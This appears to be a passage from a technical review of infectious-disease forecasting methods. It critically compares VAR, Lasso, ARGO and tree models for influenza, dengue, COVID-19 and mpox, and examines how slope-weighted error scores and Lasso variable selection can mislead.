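The two VARs are harder to compare than they appear in the table because they were scored on different sets of dates and places. Four weeks ahead, the naive forecast's RMSE was 1,253 admissions on the set for the VAR with added history and 996 on the set for the VAR without it. The VAR without added history had the smaller RMSE in admissions, 1,045 against 1,092. Dividing by the naive error is sensible, but it can't fully correct for the difference between the sets. ARIMA's set was much closer to the one for the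 VAR with added history, with a naive RMSE of 1,215.

RMSE also depends mostly on the largest series. ARIMA did particularly well for the United States as a whole, but the extended VAR beat the naive forecast in more locations than ARIMA did. The VAR might therefore have been more useful to a small state than it appears from the table.

The ensemble was more accurate than both of its component models one week ahead, but less accurate than ARIMA alone at longer horizons. Meyer and colleagues reset its weights every week from the errors of the previous six weeks, separately for each place and horizon, so the weights could easily reflect noise. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) reports similar results from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where weighting models by past performance worked well when their accuracy was stable and less well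 when it varied from week to week.

Even so, the entry finished fourth among 20 teams. Only 12 of 18 models beat the naive forecast that season, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024).

### Gradient-boosted trees replace the VAR

The team replaced the VAR with gradient-boosted trees for 2023–24. A decision tree sorts past weeks by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the previous week's admissions exceeded 50, and forecasts the average outcome of each group. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can represent relations that a linear model can't, such as growth slowing once admissions are high, but they need a lot of data, and Meyer and colleagues could train them only because of the added history.

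They tuned three versions and chose the settings by their relative error over all horizons combined. The table shows the lowest of the three errors at each horizon, which slightly overstates the trees' accuracy. It omits the first horizon because that outcome was already public when teams submitted. UMass-flusion, another team's entry, also combined boosted trees with older data.

| Horizon | UMass-flusion | Meyer and colleagues' trees | ARIMA | CDC ensemble |
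|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.643 | 0.838 | 0.885 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.706 | 0.878 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 0.699 | 0.859 | 0.934 |

Nobody ran the VAR that season, so it cannot be compared directly with the trees. But ARIMA's relative errors were somewhat higher than the year before, and the trees beat ARIMA by about 20% at the two longer horizons. The VAR's margin over ARIMA was never close to that large.

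The CDC ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, did better than 27 of 28 models in CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, all except UMass-flusion, but it looks mediocre here. Different scoring methods explain much of the difference. CDC leaves out the national forecasts and applies the weighted interval score (WIS) to the logarithm of admissions, which gives large states less weight than RMSE does.

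### Which models lead now

Boosted trees have not consistently ranked first. For 2024–25, the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists PSI-PROF as best on WIS, at 128.6 against 140.8 for the CDC ensemble. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) instead ranks its own model, Influpaint, first of 36, with a WIS of 97.9. The two winning scores are so far apart that they must be averages over different sets of forecasts.

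Influpaint adapts a technique for filling in missing parts of images, treating the coming weeks as the missing part. It ranked eleventh on weighted interval score (WIS) relative to a baseline, and 24th of 27 on plain WIS the season before. A single season's ranking is therefore weak evidence for any type of model.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from ten seasons and found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models were generally better than mechanistic and machine-learning models at forecasting influenza-like illness, but not consistently better at forecasting hospital admissions. The CDC ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams also tended to be more accurate the longer they had taken part, which suggests that experience with the data matters as well as the choice of method.

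Ensemble forecasts are still less accurate when admissions change quickly. CDC noted this for the 2025–26 season in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*. By November 2026, CDC's ensemble combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups (CDC, *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions*, 2026).

### Lasso regressions with search data

Most Lasso models for forecasting influenza and dengue have a single equation for the series of interest, rather than the full set of equations in a VAR. They use the other predictors as inputs and do not forecast them jointly. The best-known family is ARGO ("autoregression with Google search data"), which Yang, Santillana and Kou introduced in 2015.

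ARGO estimates the current week's ILI percentage, which CDC publishes at least a week late. Its predictors are past ILI and this week's search volumes for phrases such as "treat flu". The model has up to 161 search terms but only 104 weeks in the fitting window, so the Lasso has to discard most of the terms. Later versions also use data from other places. ARGO2 first makes a search-based estimate for each of ten US regions, then adjusts all ten together using the national estimate and recent ILI reports. ARGOX does the same for states, but it separately estimates those whose epidemics are not closely connected to the rest.

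In *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, Ning, Hussain and Wang (2024) compared these models with a VAR with one lag. For the ten regions, the VAR was about as accurate as the naive forecast. For 51 states and cities, the VAR's average RMSE was 1.855 percentage points, compared with 0.680 for the naive forecast and 0.578 for ARGOX.

An unpenalized VAR is expected to forecast less accurately as the number of series grows. If Ning and colleagues fitted theirs to the same 104 weeks as ARGO, each state's equation had 52 coefficients and 103 rows. By the exact formula for independent predictors, estimation noise would then double the squared error and raise RMSE by about 40%. The VAR's actual RMSE was 2.7 times the naive forecast's, so the noise was probably worse than the formula predicts, or the relations between states changed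 from season to season. A penalized VAR on the same data would have been informative.

### Dengue in five countries

Rangarajan, Mody and Marathe (2019) compared the Lasso with stepwise selection in *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*. They forecast monthly dengue cases in five countries, using each country's own past cases and ten search terms, but no other country's cases. They also forecast weekly influenza-like illness in the United States, adding electronic health records and 129 search terms.

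The stepwise method adds or removes one predictor at a time, based on how much the change affects the likelihood of the data. The table gives RMSE relative to the naive forecast, one month ahead for dengue and one week ahead for ILI.

| Series | Lasso | ARGO | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, dengue | 0.734 | 0.893 | 0.616 |
| Taiwan, dengue | 1.905 | 2.180 | 0.398 |
| Thailand, dengue | 0.865 | 0.715 | 0.484 |
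| Brazil, dengue | 0.784 | 0.394 | 0.504 |
| Mexico, dengue | 0.861 | 0.680 | 0.566 |
| United States, ILI | 0.312 | 0.315 | 0.263 |

Stepwise selection was more accurate than the plain Lasso in all six series and less accurate than ARGO only in Brazil. ARGO is also a Lasso, but with penalty weights tuned for each country. This tuning apparently halved the error in Brazil, but the plain Lasso did better in Singapore. ARGO used two years of data at a time and the plain Lasso used four, but Rangarajan and colleagues found that the length of this window made little difference to the Lasso's results.

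In Taiwan, the Lasso's RMSE was nearly twice the naive forecast's, about 4,400 cases against 2,330. Yet its average percentage error was 49%, compared with 158% for the naive forecast and 63% for stepwise selection. The Lasso was quite accurate in most months but missed badly when cases were high. Its estimates of the seasonal peaks were off by about 5,600 cases, compared with about 1,600 for stepwise selection. For a health department preparing for outbreaks, accuracy in high-case months matters more than percentage error in months with few cases.

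Taiwan also strongly affects the averages. Rangarajan and colleagues report that stepwise selection lowered RMSE by an average of 26% relative to ARGO across the five countries. Without Taiwan, the average reduction is about 13%.

The selection method alone doesn't explain these results. Rangarajan and colleagues removed the seasonal pattern from the data for their own stepwise method before selecting predictors. The two Lasso models could capture that pattern only through lags of 1 to 12 and 24 months, which gave them 23 candidate predictors, compared with 15 for the stepwise method. In Taiwan, the stepwise method also used a stronger transformation of the counts, and its lead over ARGO is smaller with the ordinary logarithm.

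In a cleaner test, they generated synthetic series from sparse models with known coefficients, fitted autoregressions with the Lasso and with stepwise selection, and found that stepwise selection recovered the true model much more accurately. This fits the Lasso's tendency to keep predictors that don't belong. But the test measured whether each method found the right predictors, and a few extra ones with small coefficients may do a forecast little harm. Data from an exactly sparse model also suit stepwise selection, because it adds predictors one by one.

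The tests also used revised data. Rangarajan and colleagues calculated a skill score, with a maximum of 1, for forecasts of ILI one week ahead. The stepwise method scored 0.98 with the revised data and 0.95 with the data available at the time, so its shortfall from a perfect score was more than twice as large with the data available at the time.

### Dengue in Singapore's neighbourhoods

In *Neighbourhood level real-time forecasting of dengue cases in tropical urban Singapore*, Chen, Ong and colleagues (2018) forecast dengue at a much finer scale. They divided the residential areas into 315 one-kilometre squares and forecast weekly cases in each, using a separate Lasso regression for each horizon from one to twelve weeks.

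A VAR with 315 series and eight lags would have about 794,000 coefficients. Chen and colleagues used one equation per horizon for all neighbourhoods, with 73 predictors:

| Predictors | Number |
|---|---|
| The neighbourhood's own cases at eight lags, with their squares, cubes and square roots | 32 |
| Total cases within 1 km, and from 1 to 2 km away, at eight lags | 16 |
| Temperature and humidity at five lags | 20 |
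| National cases, cases weighted by movement into the area, building age, greenery and transport links | 5 |

Six years of data from every neighbourhood gave more than 90,000 rows. Although many of these rows are related, estimation noise was probably a minor problem, so least squares might have forecast almost as well as the Lasso.

Singapore's environment agency can inspect about a tenth of the neighbourhoods intensively, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the forecasts picked out the 10% with the most cases. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen high-risk neighbourhood gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen low-risk one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On data from 2016, which they had not used to fit the model, the AUC was above 0.80 for forecasts up to five weeks ahead. Ranking neighbourhoods by their average cases in past years gave 0.78, and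 the Lasso forecasts were about as good as this ranking from six weeks ahead.

The improvement is modest, and the benchmark is easy to beat because it ignores all recent cases. Ranking neighbourhoods by last week's count would have been a better test of what the regression adds.

A neighbourhood's own recent cases mattered most, while cases in nearby neighbourhoods had an effect close to zero at every lag. This does not show that dengue stays within a square kilometre, because the equation also included national cases and a measure of infections arriving from elsewhere, based on mobile-phone movements. Higher values of both raised the forecast, and together they may have already accounted for most of the effect of proximity.

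### Admissions in neighbouring states

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) adapted ARGO to COVID-19 in *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data*. Their equation for each state includes the latest hospital admissions in bordering states, the state's own admissions, cases and vaccinations, eleven search terms and the day of the week. A state with four neighbours has 31 predictors. The fitting window is only 56 days, and the last ten carry 89% of the weight, so least squares would estimate the coefficients poorly.

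The table gives the average RMSE across the states for 2021, in admissions per week.

| Model | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO version | 171 | 374 |
| Autoregression with seven daily lags | 193 | 399 |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble | 259 | 428 |
| Naive forecast | 266 | 469 |

About three-quarters of the improvement over the naive forecast came from the simple autoregression, which uses only a state's own admissions. The remaining quarter came from everything else in the model, including admissions in neighbouring states. Wang and colleagues did not test the model without the neighbours' admissions. However, their national model doesn't use neighbours' data, and its advantage over the autoregression one week ahead was 27%, compared with 12% for the states. The neighbours' admissions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the model did well.

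The gains also varied by state. In Vermont, the naive forecast had a slightly lower RMSE than the ARGO version at both horizons, and in Idaho it was better one week ahead. The comparison with the hub ensemble is less fair than the others because the hub's teams made their forecasts in real time, while Wang and colleagues made theirs afterwards.

### Where the gains come from

A Lasso forecast with many predictors can be more accurate than a simple one because it uses counts from other jurisdictions, because it uses additional kinds of data, or because the penalty improves the coefficient estimates. Telling these explanations apart requires changing one factor at a time.

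The clearest evidence is that additional data improves forecasts. Meyer and colleagues ran ARIMA with and without the ILI-based history on the same weeks. In 2022–23, the history lowered RMSE by 30% one week ahead and by 56% four weeks ahead, and without it ARIMA did worse than the naive forecast at every horizon. Delphi tried several extra inputs for its own autoregression of hospital admissions. According to its *season summary 2025 presentation*, emergency-department visits improved the score more than Google search data or wastewater measurements did, while adding more lags made little difference.

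The best comparison for judging the penalty is between ARGO and ARGO-C, a version by Ning and colleagues that first groups search terms with similar histories, then uses a sparse group Lasso instead of the Lasso on the same data. ARGO-C had a lower RMSE than ARGO, by 6% nationally, 2–8% for the regions and under 2% for the states. The national gain could be due to chance, and ARGO had the lower error in four of eleven seasons. These figures compare two penalties, and the gain from using a penalty rather than none must be far larger when there are more search terms than weeks.

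None of these studies isolates how much other places' counts improve accuracy. The FluSight VAR and ARIMA differ not only in their use of other states' counts but also in their penalty, lags and treatment of past errors. Chen and colleagues measured how much nearby cases changed the forecast, but not how much less accurate it would be without them. A direct test would fit the same Lasso to the same weeks twice, once with lagged counts from all places and once with only each place's own.

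## Forecasting mpox in eight US jurisdictions

Craddock and colleagues came close to running this test on mpox. They forecast weekly cases in 2024 with a VAR-Lasso, which could use the past counts of all eight jurisdictions, and with an AR-Lasso, which could use only those of the jurisdiction being forecast. The VAR-Lasso's error was 12% smaller. But they gave no weight to weeks when cases were not rising, and some of the errors they report are smaller than should be possible given the random variation in weekly counts.

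### Data and design

The data are CDC's weekly counts for the 99 weeks from 1 January 2023 to 24 November 2024. They exclude the 2022 outbreak, when US cases peaked at about 3,000 a week, according to CDC's *Monkeypox Virus Surveillance* (2026). There were fewer than 150 cases a week throughout 2023. If the data had included 2022, the few months of the outbreak would have dominated a least squares fit.

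The jurisdictions are New York City, Los Angeles County, San Diego County, and the states of Texas, Florida, Illinois, Georgia and Washington. Together they had 57% of US cases in 2023 and 52% in 2024. Craddock and colleagues chose them for their high case totals over both years, but a forecaster in January 2024 could not have known the 2024 totals.

The researchers smoothed each series with a centred four-week average and differenced it once. For each of 42 weeks between January and November 2024, they fitted a VAR-Lasso with 25 lags to data ending two weeks earlier. They used the BigVAR software and chose λ by cross-validation.

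The first fit, to the 2023 data, had only 26 rows, with outcomes from July to December. The last fit had about 70 rows. Each equation has 201 coefficients, far more than the number of rows in any fit. Smoothing also makes neighbouring rows overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of independent rows would.

Craddock and colleagues chose 25 lags because they found correlations between jurisdictions' counts at lags of up to 25 weeks. One year of data provides only 27 pairs of weeks for calculating a correlation at lag 25. They do not say whether they also used the 2024 data to choose the number of lags. If they did, they used data from the weeks they were forecasting.

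They fitted the AR-Lasso with a different program, sparseVAR, so some of the difference between the two models could come from how the programs scale the data or choose λ. Using one program and one rule for λ would have isolated the effect of the cross lags.

The naive forecast, the average of the last four weekly counts, is a weak benchmark when cases are rising. If cases rise by one a week, the naive forecast for two weeks ahead is 3.5 cases too low, whereas repeating the latest count would be 2 too low.

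### Errors weighted by the rise in cases

Health departments most need to act when cases are rising, so Craddock and colleagues weighted each error by the size of the rise. With $\tilde y_t$ for the smoothed count, the weight for week $t$ is

$$w_t = \max(\tilde y_t - \tilde y_{t-1},\ 0)$$

and the slope-weighted errors are

$$\text{RMSE}_w = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t(\hat y_t - y_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t}} \qquad \text{MAE}_w = \frac{\sum_t w_t|\hat y_t - y_t|}{\sum_t w_t} \qquad \text{bias}_w = \frac{\sum_t w_t(\hat y_t - y_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

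Suppose the smoothed count rises by 2 one week and by 1 the next, then falls by 3, and the forecast errors are −1, 2 and 5 cases. The weights are 2, 1 and 0, so the slope-weighted RMSE is $\sqrt{(2\times1 + 1\times4)/3}$, or about 1.4. The ordinary RMSE is 3.2, because it includes the error of 5 in the week when cases fell.

For all jurisdictions together, the results were:

| Slope-weighted error | VAR-Lasso | AR-Lasso | Naive forecast |
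|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| MAE | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| Bias | −0.19 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

The VAR-Lasso's MAE was 7% lower than the AR-Lasso's, and its RMSE was 12% lower. RMSE gives large errors more weight, so the VAR-Lasso's advantage probably came partly from avoiding a few large errors.

### Results by jurisdiction

The table lists the jurisdictions by how much the VAR-Lasso reduced RMSE relative to the AR-Lasso. All errors are slope-weighted.

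| Jurisdiction | RMSE, VAR-Lasso | RMSE, AR-Lasso | RMSE, naive | Change from AR-Lasso | MAE, VAR-Lasso | MAE, AR-Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 | −44% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles County | 1.95 | 2.60 | 2.70 | −25% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Illinois | 2.10 | 2.60 | 2.60 | −19% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| San Diego County | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.50 | −11% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| New York City | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.10 | −6% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
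| Texas | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.30 | −4% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Georgia | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | +8% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Florida | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 | +14% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The VAR-Lasso had a lower RMSE than the AR-Lasso in six of the eight jurisdictions and a lower RMSE than the naive forecast in seven. Craddock and colleagues write that it also had a lower MAE than the AR-Lasso in six, but in their table its MAE was lower in five and tied in New York City and Texas.

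If the jurisdictions count equally, Washington, Los Angeles County and Illinois account for about 97% of the net reduction in squared error relative to the AR-Lasso. In the other five, the gains and losses nearly cancel. Washington improved the most but had the fewest cases, only 47 in 2024, or about one a week, so a single small outbreak could have produced most of its improvement.

In San Diego County, cases began to rise in June 2024 and peaked at seven a week in July. The AR-Lasso and the naive forecast both underestimated the rise. The VAR-Lasso came closer, relying most on Illinois's counts from about 23 weeks earlier.

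Craddock and colleagues suggest that outbreaks in Florida may depend more on local transmission, in which case other places' counts would mostly add noise. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. With eight jurisdictions, one could also easily do worse by chance.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the weeks in which cases rise rewards high forecasts. Suppose a county has 4 cases this week and is equally likely to have 2 or 6 next week. For simplicity, the weights here use raw counts instead of smoothed ones.

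| Forecast every time | Ordinary RMSE | Slope-weighted RMSE | Slope-weighted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cases | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 6 cases | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

Always forecasting 6 gets a perfect slope-weighted score, even though it is a false alarm half the time, because all the false alarms fall in weeks with a weight of zero.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general rule. If a squared error is multiplied by a weight $w(Y)$ that depends on the outcome $Y$, the forecast with the lowest expected score is

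$$\frac{E[Y\,w(Y)]}{E[w(Y)]}$$

Here $E$ is the average over all possible outcomes. In the example, the formula gives 6. If next week's count instead has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, the formula gives 6.9, although the chance of seven or more cases is only about 11%.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the same problem in public debate. After a financial crisis or an earthquake, people judge forecasters by whether they predicted it, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster looks wise. To demonstrate the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and compared the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 higher. Over all outcomes, the mean squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, they were 2.12 and 1.61, so the inflated forecast scored better. The effect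 is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as small weekly counts are.

Craddock and colleagues fitted their model by ordinary penalized least squares, so they did not train it to overpredict, but their measure can favour whichever model forecasts higher. A rough check is to remove each model's average error. Adding 0.56 cases to every AR-Lasso forecast would bring its slope-weighted bias to zero and lower its slope-weighted RMSE from 2.00 to 1.92, closing about a third of the gap to the VAR-Lasso. The rest must come from forecasts that were higher in some weeks than in others, as early warning requires. However, a model that predicts many rises, only some of which happen, would get the same credit.

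The bias figures are also easy to misread, since even a perfectly calibrated forecast is too low on average in weeks selected because cases rose, like the forecast of 4 in the example. Craddock and colleagues interpret the VAR-Lasso's −0.19 as much less systematic under-prediction than the AR-Lasso's −0.56. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows this selection effect for Poisson counts. Forecasts tend to underestimate the counts that turn out high and overestimate those that turn out low. When the count is zero, the forecast always looks too high, because an expected count is never negative.

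Tichy recommends grouping weeks by the forecast instead of the outcome. A health department could take all the weeks for which the model forecast about six cases and check whether the actual counts averaged six. Too many false alarms would lower that average.

This is a good check on a single model but can mislead when ranking two. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, shows that if the forecasts determine which cases count, a forecaster can adjust them to include favourable cases or avoid unfavourable ones. He instead splits the squared error into a part for low values and a part for high values, divided at a threshold $a$. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, the part for high values works out as:

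| | Outcome below $a$ | Outcome at or above $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast below $a$ | 0 | $(y-a)^2$ |
| Forecast at or above $a$ | $(x-a)^2 + 2(x-a)(a-y)$ | $(y-x)^2$ |

With a threshold of 4, always forecasting 6 scores 0 when the count is 6 and 12 when it is 2, for an average of 6. Forecasting 4 scores 4 and 0, for an average of 2, so the honest forecast now has the better score. For any threshold set in advance, no forecast scores better on average than the true expected count. The threshold could therefore be the latest count available on the forecast date. The score would then emphasize rises, as Craddock and colleagues intended, but would also penalize false alarms.

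A simpler remedy is to publish ordinary RMSE and MAE beside the weighted versions, but Craddock and colleagues give only the weighted ones. Lerch and colleagues found that focusing a score on extremes did not generally make it easier to identify the better of two forecasts, even with a score that forecasters can't exploit.

How strongly the slope weights reward high forecasts depends on whether the forecasts are scored against raw or smoothed counts. In a centred four-week average, the count for week $t$ is part of both $\tilde y_t$ and $\tilde y_{t-1}$, so it cancels out of the weight, which depends only on whether counts after week $t$ are higher than counts before it. With raw counts as the target, a chance excess in week $t$ therefore doesn't increase that week's weight, and only real trends make the weights reward high forecasts. With smoothed counts, chance excesses in later weeks also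 have this effect, because those counts are part of both the weight and the target.

### Errors below the noise floor

The formulas for the slope-weighted errors use raw counts as the target, but the reported errors look too small for that. New York City had 392 cases in the first 47 weeks of 2024, an average of 8.3 a week. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, even a forecast of the exact expected count for every week would have an RMSE of about 2.9, the square root of the average count, because actual counts vary by chance. The VAR-Lasso's reported RMSE was 1.50.

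The next table shows the same comparison for every jurisdiction. Averaging four weeks halves the random variation, so it also halves the floor for a smoothed target.

| Jurisdiction | Cases per week, 2024 | Floor, raw counts | Floor, four-week average | Reported RMSE, VAR-Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| Texas | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.10 |
| Los Angeles County | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.95 |
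| Florida | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.80 |
| Illinois | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.10 |
| San Diego County | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Georgia | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| Washington | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

In six jurisdictions, the reported error is below the floor for raw counts, and in Washington it equals the floor. Most of these differences could be chance in any one jurisdiction, but the errors of real forecasts should be clearly above the floor, since nobody knows the expected count exactly. Overdispersion would raise the floor further.

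New York City is the hardest to explain. The slope weights change which weeks matter, but an RMSE of 1.50 would be at the floor only if the weeks with rising cases averaged 2.25 cases, about a quarter of the city's usual number. Overfitting doesn't explain the low error either, because the naive forecast has no coefficients to fit and its RMSE was only 2.10. Even if the expected count never changes, the mean of four noisy counts should miss a fifth count by about 3.2 on average.

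The most likely explanation is that Craddock and colleagues scored the forecasts against smoothed counts. All eight errors are above the floor for a four-week average, and the paper describes the overall RMSE as a deviation from the "observed trend". Smoothing the whole series before cutting it off at the forecast date, which would leak later counts into the model, could also have lowered the errors. Craddock and colleagues do not specify which counts they used as the target or how they smoothed the last weeks before each forecast, but others can check their public code.

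If the target was smoothed, the comparison between the three models can still be fair, provided that they all had the same target and none had access to later data. But it would show how well they forecast a trend, not the number of cases in a given week. For example, if New York City's health department used the RMSE of 1.50 to put a 95% range around a forecast of 8.3 cases, the range would run from about 5.4 to 11.3. Even if 8.3 were the right expected count, the actual count would fall inside that range in only about 70% of weeks.

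### Could the 12% be chance?

Craddock and colleagues do not report a test of whether the VAR-Lasso's advantage could be due to chance. Lerch and colleagues describe the usual one, the Diebold–Mariano test. For each week, the forecaster subtracts one model's score from the other's, then calculates

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference over $n$ weeks, and $\hat\sigma$ measures how much the difference varies. Two-week-ahead forecasts made in successive weeks share part of their error, so $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the differences plus twice the covariance between neighbouring weeks. A value of $t$ beyond about ±2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

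The difference in squared error between the AR-Lasso and the VAR-Lasso is $2.00^2 - 1.75^2$, or about 0.94. If all 42 weeks had equal weight, this difference would pass the test only if $\hat\sigma$ were below about 3.1. The slope weights make the requirement stricter, because they exclude weeks without a rise and give a few sharp rises a lot of influence. The jurisdictions' outbreaks can overlap, so they do not provide eight independent tests, and the forecaster would have to combine their scores within each week before testing.

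The choice of smoothing also favours the published result. Craddock and colleagues tried raw counts and averages over two, three, four and five weeks. On the same 42 weeks they use to report the VAR-Lasso's accuracy, its errors were largest with raw counts and the two-week average, smallest with the four-week average, and larger again with five weeks. They then adopted the four-week average. Choosing one of five settings for all jurisdictions probably lowers the reported error only slightly. But if the target was smoothed with the same window each time, the errors are not comparable, because a four-week average is easier to forecast than a raw count.

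A stricter procedure would choose the window again at each forecast date, using only the errors of earlier forecasts. The first few choices would be based on almost no data, but the reported errors would include any extra error caused by choosing a poor window.

### Prediction intervals

Craddock and colleagues also give 95% prediction intervals. For the VAR-Lasso, they forecast the change in the first week, add that forecast to the data as if it had happened, refit the model and forecast the change in the second week. They then add the variances of the two changes, which is correct only if the two errors are independent.

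The intervals are too narrow if an error in the first week carries over into the second. Suppose this week's change has a coefficient of 0.5 in next week's equation, and each week's new error has a variance of 1. An error $e_1$ in the first week then adds $0.5e_1$ to the error in the second. The error in the two-week total is $1.5e_1 + e_2$, which has a variance of 3.25 instead of 2, so the interval should be about 27% wider. Craddock and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals may be too narrow, both for this reason and because the intervals don't account for uncertainty about which predictors the Lasso selects.

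The AR-Lasso's intervals came from an ordinary autoregression fitted without a penalty, which does account for the carry-over, so the widths of the two models' intervals are not comparable. The paper does not report how many of the actual counts fell inside either model's intervals, which would have been the most useful check.

### Using the forecasts in real time

All these forecasts use final case counts, but a health department running the model in January 2024 would have had incomplete counts for the most recent weeks. The department could first estimate the missing cases, but Rohrer found that the accuracy of such estimates varied between groups of New York City patients, and suggests that the number of cases and the pattern of reporting delays may be among the reasons. Accuracy would probably vary between the eight jurisdictions too.

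Craddock and colleagues list other limitations, including the short history and under-reporting that may differ between jurisdictions. The model also uses no data on travel, vaccination or sexual networks. The lack of vaccination data could matter a great deal, since a campaign can change how strongly one city's outbreak predicts another's.

The 2025 case counts now make a cleaner test possible. The United States had 2,519 mpox cases that year, down from 2,803 in 2024, but cases in September and October were double those in the same months of 2024, according to HealthDay's *CDC characterizes changing epidemiology of mpox infection* (2026). A forecaster could fix the jurisdictions, the lag order and the smoothing window in advance, smooth only past weeks, and score every week of 2025 against the raw counts. The autumn forecasts would show whether past counts from other jurisdictions give early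 warning of a rise, and the forecasts for quieter weeks would show how many false alarms they produce.

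## What a selected lag says about how disease spreads

For San Diego County, the largest coefficients in the mpox VAR-Lasso were those on Illinois's counts 23 and 24 weeks earlier. The Lasso selected those lags, but it would take more evidence to show that Illinois's counts improve San Diego's forecasts, and still more to show that infection travelled from Illinois to San Diego.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
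|---|---|
| The Lasso selected the lag | One fitted model |
| The other jurisdiction is a Granger predictor | Lower forecast error with its lags than without them, or a test that allows for the selection |
| Infection travelled from there | Evidence from outside the case counts, such as virus genomes or contact tracing |

A health department that only wants a forecast needs the second claim but not the third. It needs the third if it wants to prevent cases in its own jurisdiction by vaccinating people elsewhere.

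### Two nearly identical predictors

Suppose a forecaster predicts county B's count from last week's counts in two neighbouring counties, C and D, with all counts standardized. C's count has a correlation of 0.60 with B's, and D's has a correlation of 0.59. C's and D's counts have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. With λ = 0.2, the Lasso gives C a coefficient of 0.40. D's covariance with the part of B's count that C's term doesn't explain is then 0.59 − 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.198. This is below λ, so D's coefficient is zero.

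If the two correlations with B were swapped, the Lasso would keep D and drop C. With 100 independent weeks of data, the difference between the correlations has a standard error of about 0.016. Even if the true correlations are 0.60 for C and 0.59 for D, D would have the higher sample correlation in about a quarter of datasets. The forecasts would hardly change, but a map of the selected links would show county D instead of C.

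Faletto and Bien (2022) studied two predictors that are copies of the same hidden quantity, with equally small amounts of noise. They proved in *Cluster Stability Selection* that the Lasso tends to select one of the two, and that each is about equally likely to be selected.

### When more data do not help

The Lasso can also select a wrong predictor however long the series is. Suppose B's count depends on last week's counts in A and C, with a coefficient of 0.5 on each, and A's and C's counts are uncorrelated. County D has no effect on B, but it receives travellers from both A and C, so its counts have a correlation of 0.6 with each of theirs. With unlimited data, the Lasso gives:

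| λ | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

At the largest λ, the only county selected is D, which has no effect. A smaller λ also selects A and C, but D stays in the model at every λ above zero.

This cannot happen under the irrepresentable condition, which requires that the useful predictors not reproduce any useless one too well. We can check it by regressing each useless predictor on the useful ones, reversing the sign of any coefficient whose useful predictor has a negative effect, and adding the coefficients. Every total must lie between −1 and 1. For D the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. If D's correlations with A and C were 0.4, the total would be 0.8 and the Lasso would never select D.

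*On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* shows that this condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the Lasso to find the right predictors in large samples. A forecaster can't check it on real data, because that would require knowing which predictors are useful. The condition is most likely to fail for places like D, whose outbreaks combine those of several others.

### How many selected links are real?

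Davis and colleagues simulated 500 datasets, each with six series and 100 observations, in which six of the 36 coefficients at lag 1 were nonzero. When they chose λ by cross-validation, the Lasso kept each of the zero coefficients about half the time. Even if it always kept the six nonzero ones, about 15 of the 21 coefficients it selected at that lag would actually be zero.

If the predictors were uncorrelated, a threshold of about 0.67 standard errors would let a useless one through half the time, whereas the usual 5% test uses a threshold of about 2. Cross-validation sets such a low threshold because a small false coefficient does little harm to a forecast, while a large λ shrinks the real coefficients. The λ that forecasts best is therefore often too small for identifying links.

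Davis and colleagues proposed a two-stage method. The first stage measures how strongly each pair of series is related after removing the linear effect of all the others, and keeps the most strongly related pairs. The second ranks the remaining coefficients by size relative to their standard errors and drops the lowest-ranked. Each stage uses BIC to choose how many pairs or coefficients to keep. In the simulations, this method kept close to six coefficients on average.

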